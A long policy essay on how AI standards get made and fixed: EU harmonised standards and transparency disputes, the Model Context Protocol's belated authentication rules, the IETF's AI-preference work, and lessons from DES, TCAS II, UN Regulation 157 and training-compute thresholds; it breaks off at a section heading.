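In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal force behind closed doors. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It also wanted a better balance of interests.

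Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that the drafters face "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the standards bodies' process or output. In a 2016 case, *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's Court of Justice had described the Commission as subjecting the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

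In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted more responsibility. It acknowledged a central role before, during and after drafting, but not a duty to open the process. It argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's 2024 ruling on public access to such standards would not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that it must refuse access to these documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

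If that argument is right, the public gains a legal right to read a standard only after the chance to change it has passed. The Commission notes that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. But commenters don't know who wrote a clause or which alternatives the working group rejected.

The committee's internal platform shows even its members only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs that expert. A code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who said what in meetings. Rules like these can help people speak freely and abandon a position their employer prefers. But they also make it nearly impossible to check Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that large technology companies dominate, or the Commission's assurance that the process is balanced.

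The complainant suggested adopting rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but not a reason to withhold the names of experts' employers and clients, because an expert can disclose an interest and still take part. The Commission's remaining concern was that publishing a group's membership or documents might affect how CEN and CENELEC earn money. This concern applies mainly to the drafts, because a list of affiliations would have little commercial value.

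The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors JTC 21 and what it does to widen participation. Anjinho still considered transparency unresolved. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public might have an overriding interest in seeing agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting to discuss how the Commission could legally require more openness.

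On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel an institution to act. The request came about a month after the citation of EN 18286, so any new openness would mostly benefit people who want to influence later standards.

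The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law may matter more, because it would be binding. According to The Brussels Times, it would require standards bodies to do more to include small businesses, civil society, academics and public authorities, and to meet new transparency requirements. Eunews reports that the Commission could also send some requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. This would give it more leverage over a slow committee, because it could credibly threaten to go elsewhere. Whether outsiders benefited would depend on how open the other organisation was.

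### International committees, public drafts and testing institutes

National delegations write the international AI standards in a joint committee of ISO and IEC called SC 42. Each country has one vote, so a small country with a few capable experts can have considerable influence. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have adopted some of the committee's work, including its standard on AI terminology, so delegates who argued over those definitions have some effect on later European texts.

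ISO/IEC 42001 shows the limits of influence in a standards body. When Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, it named the standard among the frameworks that a company could rely on in its defence. The EU refused to accept it for Article 17 of its AI Act. A delegation that had worked on the standard for years could affect how companies around the world managed AI, but lawmakers and officials elsewhere decided whether the text had legal force.

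In 2025 the US standards agency NIST announced a "zero drafts" project, in which it collects ideas from the public, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included testing AI systems and documenting datasets and models. A small organisation can send NIST a comment without joining a committee, paying for travel or persuading a national body to appoint it.

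If someone persuades NIST to include a test in a zero draft, anyone who wants it removed has to argue against it. But NIST can't stop a committee from rewriting or ignoring the draft, and other countries may distrust a text from a US government agency. The project still lets outsiders influence the agenda with little effort, and for most of them that is a better use of their time than commenting at the enquiry stage.

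AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, can also influence standards through the testing methods they share. The UK's institute released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and anyone can use or adapt it. If enough laboratories run their tests in the same way, the method can become a de facto standard before any committee considers it. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model together and found that small differences in method could change the results, which a committee needs to know before it writes a numerical limit.

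The institutes have the most control over measurement and little over how the results are used. They can show that two laboratories get different answers, but a committee, company or legislator has to decide what result is good enough. Their position also depends on the government in power. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new priorities. Engineers can keep using a published test method after such a change, so methods are a more lasting form of influence than an institute's advice.

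### Whether the Commission should draft where rights are at stake

Judging by the AI Act, working-group experts have the most direct control over the content of standards, and the Commission has the most effective veto. Publicly funded groups have gained seats and some leadership roles, but the records are closed, so it is impossible to tell which requirements exist because of them. This division of power is why some critics want the Commission to lead the drafting of standards that affect fundamental rights, with engineers as advisers.

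The argument for having officials decide, rather than a standards working group, is strongest for choices like the permitted gap between error rates for men and women. Engineering knowledge can't determine how much unequal treatment a society should accept. Parliament could question officials about their decision and a court could review it, whereas a working group answers mainly to its own members and to national standards bodies.

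The code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a partial test. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people took part. Drafting began in autumn 2024 and the final text came out in July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline but much faster than the drafting of EN 18286. However, the code is less like an engineering standard than EN 18286 is, and companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did. It does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

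Putting officials in charge would not remove industry's influence, since they would still need technical advice from companies and would face lobbying. Political priorities can also shift. The Commission asked for AI standards in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it was proposing to postpone the duties those standards support. To take charge, the Commission would also need far more staff, since its review of the existing drafts took about a dozen officials from several departments.

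Dividing the work would be more practical. The Commission could decide which groups a test must compare and how large a difference is acceptable, then ask CEN and CENELEC to write a reproducible way to measure that difference. It would have to include those decisions in its request, before the experts began drafting. The standards for general-purpose models would be a good place to try this, because the Commission has not yet written its request for them.

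## When company protocols become the standard first

The EU's first AI standard took 41 months to go from request to citation. In the 24 months after November 2024, the AI company Anthropic published a protocol, Anthropic's main competitors adopted it, and the protocol's maintainers revised it four times. No standards body approved any of the five versions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to move a meeting. The assistant contacts a calendar program, called an MCP server, and receives a list of the server's functions, described in plain language. The model picks one, and the server changes the calendar. Servers for email or company databases work the same way.

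### How one company's specification spreads

Without a shared protocol, connecting ten assistants to a hundred tools could take a thousand separate connections. A shared protocol reduces this to one piece of software for each assistant and each tool, or 110 in total. Anthropic also gave away much of the code this required. Each tool that adopted the protocol made it more useful to assistants, and each assistant that adopted it made it more useful to tools, which is how lock-in begins. According to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), MCP became the de facto way to connect AI agents to tools within a year.

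The decisive period was shorter than that. OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, announced its support for the protocol on 26 March 2025, less than five months after the date of the first version, and Google followed in April. At ISO, the vote on whether to start a project can take 12 weeks by itself.

Outsiders had almost no chance to influence the first version because they did not know the protocol existed until Anthropic published it. After that, they could influence only revisions, while more software came to depend on the protocol each month.

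### Security rules added after release

Authentication establishes who is connecting to a server, and authorisation determines what they may do there. The first version of MCP left both to developers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, link this to the protocol's origins in connecting programs on one computer. That choice was defensible for a server that reads files on its owner's laptop, but poor once people began putting servers on the internet.

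The Model Context Protocol (2025) change log for March lists the protocol's first authorisation framework. It uses OAuth, an existing standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account through a temporary token instead of their password.

| Version | Months since the first | Main change to access control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | 0 | None required |
| 26 March 2025 | 5 | OAuth framework; servers advised to let unknown client programs register automatically |
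| 18 June 2025 | 7 | Each token must name the server it is for, and the server must check |
| 25 November 2025 | 13 | A different way of identifying client programs becomes the preferred one |
| 28 July 2026 | 21 | Automatic registration deprecated; clients must check who issued an authorisation if the response includes the issuer's name |

The first addition came out on the same day as OpenAI's announcement. By then, unofficial directories listed thousands of servers, although many ran only on their users' own machines. When Anthropic gave up ownership of the protocol in December 2025, it counted more than 10,000 active public servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found 21,643 servers in the project's public registry in August 2026.

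An early fix can itself need fixing, as automatic registration did. Maintainers recommended it in March 2025 because there were too many client programs for each server's owner to approve by hand. They deprecated it in July 2026. Under a rule they adopted at the same time, a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least another year, so developers can keep using automatic registration until at least July 2027.

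### Whether the additions reached deployed servers

Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live. About 41 per cent let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29 per cent relied on a fixed key or token, and 30 per cent used OAuth. They published these results 14 months after OAuth entered the specification.

Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, which makes the total less alarming. But one belonged to a business that had meant to keep it internal, and it exposed more than 5,000 records, including customers' names and addresses.

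Using OAuth did not guarantee that a server was secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Nearly 97 per cent had flaws related to automatic registration, but the researchers had selected servers that offered it. They also had to exclude 316 servers behind strict company access controls. The sample therefore probably left out the best-protected servers, and the result does not mean that every OAuth server is flawed.

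Padilla confirmed 640 servers in July 2026 and audited 414 of them. Almost 92 per cent lacked OAuth, but some of these may have used a fixed key, so the figure is not comparable with the 41 per cent that had no authentication. He also found that 41.6 per cent of the servers he had confirmed in one scan were gone three days later, though some may only have been offline temporarily.

*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) suggests that servers built in the protocol's first year still reflect its early assumptions, and some surely do. But if servers come and go this quickly, many of the unprotected ones must be new, and their developers had an authorisation framework available from the start. They could ignore it because authorisation remained optional. Making the framework available earlier might have improved the tutorials and sample code that developers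 copied, but making authorisation the default would probably have done more.

Evidence about which version people use is mixed. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 341 client programs and found that by August 2025 only 95 supported the connection method introduced that March. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that 89.4 per cent of 12,520 exposed services were on the March 2025 version in April 2026, when two newer versions existed. The Censys figure may overstate the lag, because servers then had to answer with the version a client requested if they supported it. A scanner that requested the March version would therefore have counted even up-to-date servers that supported it as using that version.

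A substantial minority of remote servers thus adopted the late additions, often in a flawed form. None of these studies followed the same servers over time, so they cannot show how many owners added protection after each revision.

### Whether fast protocols are fast to fix

Defenders of company protocols can reply that whoever publishes quickly can also repair quickly, and this is true of the specification's text. MCP had an authorisation framework in less than five months, whereas the first standardised fixes for the internet's older protocols took 14 to 24 years. According to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, MCP's maintainers published a release candidate for the July 2026 revision on 21 May and gave developers ten weeks to test it.

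Repairing the products is much slower. Anthropic does not operate most of the servers, so a new version of MCP, like a fix to BGP, protects people only as thousands of separate developers install it.

Speed also depends on whether the publisher agrees that something is wrong. In April 2026, Ox Security reported what it considered a serious design weakness in Anthropic's official MCP software kits. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and left individual projects to protect themselves. Ox Security sells security products, so it has some reason to present the problem as severe. Still, if a vendor wrongly decides that no fix is needed, hundreds of projects each have to make a correction that the vendor could have made once.

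Maintainers are also taking longer to release revisions, for good reasons. The first three came after gaps of about five, three and five months, but the fourth took eight. The fourth was disruptive because it removed the exchange that used to open every connection and deprecated three other features (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Maintainers must now give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, which protects developers from sudden changes but also keeps weak features in use for longer.

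### A committee that started before practice had settled

The IETF's work on AI crawlers is a useful comparison because a formal body tried to act early. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages they may fetch. But a newspaper might want a search engine to fetch its articles and still object to an AI company training a model on them. In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group to create a shared way for websites to express such preferences.

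The vocabulary and the means of attaching it to content were both originally due on 31 August 2025, according to the group's history in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Minutes in the same source show that in July the group was still aiming for something "good enough to be shipped quickly". A final call for agreement within the group then failed, and in September the deadlines moved to August 2026. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an unofficial, machine-generated account of the November meetings, describes the group as effectively "back to square one".

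Much of the dispute was about what the terms should cover. Search engines train AI models to rank pages, so a broad ban on training might have removed a site from search results. Some participants wanted a general category for automated processing so that publishers could refuse uses nobody had thought of. Others objected that this category would also cover screen readers for blind people, and the group dropped it. Publishers wanted a separate way to stop AI systems from using their pages to answer questions, because such answers were replacing visits to their sites.

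Participants also disagreed about what legal weight a preference would have. Several argued that balancing the interests of publishers and readers was a job for legislators. The permitted error gap in the EU's AI standards raises the same question.

Even the meaning of "training" changed within a few months. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a strong preference in the room for a definition covering AI models in general. The definition in the August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), covers only models that generate content, so it would not apply to training a spam filter. The draft has two categories, training and search, and a warning that the text does not reflect consensus. It leaves recipients free to decide whether to follow a preference, since the IETF had put technical enforcement outside the group's scope.

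Companies also moved first on AI training opt-outs. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a draft that would let a site state one training preference in robots.txt for every participating company. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports that the three companies announced the same day that they would honour it. Anthropic had already begun work on it. Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027. Google's announcement gives only the year 2027, but its crawler documentation specifies early 2027. Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF and lapses in May 2027 unless he renews it.

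The companies do not all interpret the line the same way. If a site refuses training and does not set Google's own control separately, Google also stops the Gemini app from using the site's pages in answers. Microsoft treats training and use in answers as separate choices. A publisher that adds the line could therefore lose readers at Google but not at Microsoft, which is the kind of inconsistency a finished standard should prevent.

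Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* quotes Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition, accusing the companies of using their "collective weight" to force a de facto standard on everyone else. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* reports Google's position that websites can benefit from the agreed part while talks on the rest continue. Both have a point. The group had missed its first deadline by more than a year, and publishers will get something usable. But the companies adopted the part they could accept, and now have less reason to compromise on AI answers.

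The working group still influenced the result, because Kelley used its definition of training. The group's draft was useful to the companies before anyone had approved it. This is a good reason for someone joining a slow committee to finish the definitions first.

The delay also did harm that nobody can undo. Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* points out that the new line does nothing about pages that companies have already collected. Between the original deadline and Microsoft's start date, a newspaper that publishes 100 articles a day will have published about 52,000. During that time, it could block only the individual companies' crawlers it knew about.

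### Who can still intervene

The company that publishes a protocol has the most influence over it with the least effort, because it writes the first version and the code that others copy. Anthropic could have left authentication optional for local servers but made its software require it by default before opening a server to the internet. Developers could still have switched this protection off, but only deliberately.

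In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on budgets and membership, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical content. Anyone can write a proposal, but it needs a sponsor among the maintainers. Finding a sponsor is much easier than winning over a series of national standards bodies, though the public has no vote.

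A foundation can also control the use of a name. Another Linux Foundation body allows cloud software to carry the "Certified Kubernetes" mark only if it passes tests. A similar mark for MCP servers could require authentication, and the public registry could exclude remote servers that lack it. The registry would need more information to do this well. *Same Name, Different Server* found that none of the 72,606 version records included tool definitions, so nobody can use the registry to check whether a server's tools have changed.

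Large customers can act without waiting for a revision. Dhamsania describes how Microsoft issues narrow, short-lived tokens even for traffic inside its own network. It also advises companies to route requests through a gateway, a checkpoint that rejects any request without a valid token. One gateway can protect many outdated servers, but only for the company that runs it. Makers of popular AI assistants could have a wider effect by refusing to connect to remote servers without authentication, much as Google and Yahoo did with unverified bulk email.

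Governments can use their purchasing power to promote a standard. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, which became a de facto requirement for suppliers after a 2021 US executive order and the purchasing rules that followed. An agency could similarly buy only AI agents that comply with a particular MCP revision. But a new government can change the purchasing rules. In January 2026 the White House withdrew the common requirement that suppliers vouch for the security of their software and let each agency set its own terms. Government purchasing also failed to save the OSI network protocols in the 1990s, so it works best when other customers also want the required product.

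NIST began its work on AI agents after MCP had spread. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents. In February, when MCP was 15 months old and in its fourth version, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control their access. That month NIST also announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and security research. None of these first steps set requirements for developers.

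The concept paper listed MCP and OAuth among the existing specifications that a demonstration project might use. This was sensible because a rival protocol from NIST would have had to displace MCP where it was already in use. NIST can do more by publishing tests that show whether a server checks tokens correctly. The foundation could adopt these tests for a certification mark, and government buyers could write them into their contracts.

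## Setting safety limits before deployment

Many safety requirements are not simply pass or fail, like a test of whether an MCP server checks its tokens, but need a number, such as the length of a key or the top speed of a car that steers itself. Somebody has to choose that number before anyone has much experience of the product in use. Encryption, aviation and road vehicles each have a case where the number, or the rule based on it, later changed. AI law has two such numbers, and both are becoming outdated.

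### The 56-bit key

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, wanted a single encryption method for the government's unclassified data. IBM supplied a design, and NBS issued it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The sender and receiver share a secret key of 56 binary digits (bits), which allows 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 million billion. Someone without the key can try all the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try.

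The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) found that the National Security Agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient for the standard, and that IBM agreed it was more than adequate for commercial use. Most of the scientists the committee consulted expected the standard to be secure for at least five to ten years.

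The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had objected before NBS approved the standard. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls estimating in 1975 that a machine costing 650 million dollars could break DES in a week. He and Hellman soon lowered the figures to 20 million dollars and a day. At an NBS workshop in 1976, officials said that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. This was true, but it didn't address the proposal to build a special machine. In 1993 the engineer Michael Wiener presented a detailed design for one in *Efficient DES Key Search*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built its own and used it to win a public code-breaking contest in July 1998.

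| Year | Source of the figure | Cost of the machine | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Diffie's first estimate | $650 million | A week |
| 1976 | Most participants at the NBS workshop | $10–12 million | 6 months to 10 years to try every key |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's published estimate | $20 million | A day |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| 1998 | EFF's working machine | Under $250,000 | 56 hours in the contest |

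EFF's machine tried 88 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying every key would take about nine and a half days, and finding the right one would take half that on average, so winning in 56 hours was somewhat lucky. A key eight bits longer would have made the search 256 times longer, or more than three years on average. By January 1999, the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers had won another contest in under 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

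NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of DES, reports that NBS told early critics the key would withstand any practical attack during the standard's expected life, and promised a review every five years. The critics replied that some data stay sensitive for longer than that, and that DES would be very hard to change once many people used it.

The agency carried out the reviews and reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993. By the end of 1997 a security company had found DES in 747 products, which EFF estimated to be between a third and half of the market. NIST began work on a successor that year and approved it, as the Advanced Encryption Standard, in November 2001. NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) dates DES's withdrawal to 19 May 2005 and gives federal agencies two more years to stop using it. That period ended in May 2007, almost nine years after EFF's demonstration and 32 years after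 Diffie's first estimate.

Running DES three times with different keys was a partial remedy, giving an effective key of 112 or 168 bits. NBS and IBM's chief designer knew this in the 1970s, but NBS did not stress it in public, and NIST did not make this "Triple DES" its recommended form of DES until 1999.

The original key length was better than this record suggests. NBS expected DES to last about 15 years, which would have taken it to 1992, the year before Wiener's design. The NSA's changes to the rest of the algorithm turned out to have strengthened it, though some critics had suspected the opposite. In 1977, 56 bits was a defensible choice for a business worried about ordinary thieves, but a poor one for anybody whose secrets might interest a government with $20 million to spend. By the late 1990s, it was a poor choice for everybody.

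Switching to a longer key did not protect messages that an eavesdropper had already copied. Diffie pointed out that everything people had encrypted with DES over two decades was now vulnerable if a copy survived on a disk or tape.

### The 100-foot rule in TCAS II

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is the last protection against a mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed. The unit on each aircraft queries others nearby by radio and calculates how soon they could meet. If the time is short, it issues an order to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate their orders so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If a pilot then does the opposite, the units can swap the orders, which is called a reversal.

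The safety parameter in Version 7.0, which Europe required from 2000, was a height difference of 100 feet. The system would not order a reversal while the two aircraft stayed within that distance of each other in altitude. A margin of about that size made engineering sense because many aircraft reported their altitude in steps of 100 feet. At smaller distances, a unit could not reliably determine which aircraft was higher, and a needless reversal could itself cause a collision. But if one pilot disobeyed and both aircraft descended together, they might stay within 100 feet of each other until they hit.

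Analysts working for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, identified the weakness and proposed a software change before anyone had died. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided near Yaizu in Japan. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb, while the other followed a TCAS command to descend. One aircraft dived to avoid the other, injuring about 100 people.

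On 1 July 2002 the same pattern ended in a collision between a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seconds later their TCAS ordered a climb. They kept descending, and so did the Boeing's crew, whose own TCAS had ordered a descent. According to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the collision killed 69 people on the Tupolev and the Boeing's two pilots.

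The German accident investigation agency, BFU, published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). According to a letter to FlightGlobal about the findings, BFU said the encounter had not met the technical conditions for a TCAS reversal, but the letter's writer found it hard to imagine a more suitable situation for one. Eurocontrol later calculated that the proposed change would have made TCAS order the Boeing to climb. The aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed and the Tupolev had continued down.

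The software was one of several causes. The controller noticed the conflict late, and pilots had received contradictory advice about whether to obey him or the equipment. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, dealt with the contradiction fairly quickly, and by the end of 2003 under its procedures pilots had to follow TCAS even if a controller told them otherwise.

Correcting the software took much longer. RTCA, the American organisation that writes the technical standard for TCAS, published version 7.1 in June 2008. EU Regulation 1332/2011, issued in December 2011, required it in new aircraft from 1 March 2012 and in existing ones from 1 December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. Engineers needed some of this time to simulate a great many encounters, because a rule that prevents one collision can cause another. Still, an airline that wanted the correction in 2003 had no approved software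 to install.

### A speed limit that started low

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car on motorways while the driver does something else. Governments adopted it on 24 June 2020, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations treaty record). The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, so they were useful mainly in traffic jams. The current text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), describes this limit as a first step.

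Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation was in force. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the negotiations, lists eleven other delegations that were broadly in favour. The new limit took effect on 4 January 2023, about 27 months after the German proposal.

A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself when the driver has not taken over and it has to bring the car to a safe stop. This requires sensors that cover the sides and rear. Someone who bought a car without them cannot use the higher limit, even though the legal limit has been raised.

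The delay took away about two years in which drivers might have used such systems on faster roads, and that time cannot be recovered. It may also have caused or prevented deaths, but there is no way to know, because nobody was allowed to sell the systems and so they have no accident records. Compared with the DES and TCAS cases, the drafters chose the option whose mistakes would be easier to repair.

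The regulation also has to separate collisions that the car must avoid from those that come too suddenly. Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in from the next lane. The system has to avoid it if the time to collision, in seconds, is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where *v* is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second, and 6 is an assumed braking rate in metres per second squared. The time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by *v*, measured when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

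If the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and the other vehicle cuts in at 64 km/h, the car is closing at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. The formula gives 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. Braking at the assumed rate uses up 8.3 metres of this gap. The car closes the other 3.5 metres in 0.35 seconds, which in effect allows for the delay before full braking.

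The rule therefore covers a vehicle that cuts in 15 metres ahead but not one that cuts in 10 metres ahead. In the second case, the system still must not switch itself off, and a more general clause requires it to avoid any collision it safely can, but only the formula gives a test laboratory a definite answer.

Small changes to the assumptions would move this boundary by a few metres. If the drafters had assumed braking at 5 metres per second squared, the gap would be 13.5 metres, and at 7 it would be 10.6 metres. Delegates were still discussing the terms of the formula in February 2020, four months before governments adopted the regulation, according to a GlobalAutoRegs record of the meeting.

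### Training compute as a measure of danger

Legislators have no reliable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, so they have used the amount of computation needed to train it as a proxy. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

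A developer can calculate the measure before training begins, which is a major advantage. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

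The EU's figure covered only a handful of the largest models when negotiators settled on it in December 2023. California's higher figure had appeared that October in an executive order by President Biden, when no known model had reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated the training compute of many leading models.

| Model | Estimated operations | Epoch's confidence | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ |
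|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | Yes | Yes |

Epoch AI's list, which seems to stop in mid-2025, has 33 models at or over the EU's threshold and 22 more that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The number of models over California's threshold is growing in the same way, a few years behind. Grok-3 was the first, in February 2025, and Epoch projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

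A threshold is not necessarily failing just because more models exceed it. If a model with GPT-4's abilities was worth evaluating in 2023, the hundredth such model may be worth evaluating too, although it probably adds less risk. But the EU's threshold is already too low if the aim was to watch only the few most advanced models.

The threshold is also too high for some purposes, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that would have needed 10²⁵ operations needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁴, so it falls well below the threshold even though its abilities are the same.

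In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of reasoning. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU AI Act's threshold. Nobody has shown that R1 did serious harm that the Act's duties would have prevented. But if a later model below the threshold proves dangerous after its weights are published, correcting the threshold will not recall them.

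GPT-5 poses a different problem for the thresholds. It was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, but Epoch's researchers concluded in September 2025 that it had probably used less training compute. OpenAI had found that it could get larger gains from the later stages of training, such as practice on reasoning problems, than from a bigger initial run. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, GPT-5 was probably below California's threshold. Epoch expected OpenAI's later models to use more compute again.

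These estimates are rough. Epoch infers the compute of some models from their test scores, and when it tried this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5 could therefore be on either side of 10²⁶. The developer knows the true number, but outsiders may not be able to check it. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission, discusses how to estimate compute from hardware or the number of parameters, and how hard it is to verify undeclared training runs.

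The weakness was visible before the EU's duties began in August 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI had released o1, an early example of the shift Leicht described towards models that compute for longer when answering. Neither threshold has changed, though the Commission can adjust the EU's without a new act of Parliament.

### Who decides once the number is fixed

A fixed limit shifts decisions from the people who operate or supervise a product to the people who draft its standard. The pilot of an aircraft with TCAS II is an extreme case. According to FlightGlobal, BFU observed that the system's philosophy allows crews no procedure after a resolution advisory except following it. BFU wanted this made mandatory. The letter to FlightGlobal objected that a mandatory manoeuvre must be known to work, and that the TCAS logic fails in some conflicts among three or more aircraft.

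The BFU has the better argument when two aircraft are involved. TCAS can separate them only if both crews follow its instructions within a few seconds. If one pilot uses personal judgement instead, the other aircraft's instructions become wrong. But the objection does show that if pilots may not depart from the logic, the people who control it have a stronger duty to correct it quickly, and 13 years was a long time to leave pilots with a known fault.

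Drafters can also leave part of the decision to national regulators. At 60 km/h, Regulation 157 requires a car to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. Above that speed, the rules of the country where the car is driving apply. National regulators can then set a longer distance for their own roads, but manufacturers have to program cars for each country's rules.

Firms also have a reason to build exactly what the limit requires. In the 1980s, a company selling a 64-bit cipher would have had to persuade customers to pay for protection that the government called unnecessary, and the cipher would not have worked with their DES equipment. US policy reinforced this incentive. EFF complained that the government had long pressed companies to use DES or something weaker.

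A compute threshold makes such planning easy. A developer who wanted to build a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B without crossing the EU's threshold could stop training after about 4.1 trillion tokens. Firms may also stay well below a limit for their own reasons. Mercedes-Benz's lane keeping system received German approval for 95 km/h only in December 2024, almost two years after the UN limit had risen to 130 km/h.

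When every company builds to the same limit, a mistake in that limit affects every product. EFF's machine could attack any message protected by a single DES key, regardless of which company had made the software. If each company had chosen its own key length, some customers would have been safe, but many others would have been worse off. NIST's history describes secret and home-made ciphers that experts broke within days, and a bank with no cryptographers was much safer with DES than with one of those. Because a common limit spreads competent choices as well as errors, it is worth spending more effort on choosing it than any one company would.

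The clearest benefit of a numerical limit is that inspectors can check compliance without arguing about what "adequate" means. They can read a key length from a product's documentation or measure a car's speed on a test track. But people may treat passing the check as proof of safety. When EFF cracked a DES-encrypted message in 1998, products with 56-bit keys still met the published DES standard.

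### The case for a limit that is hard to loosen

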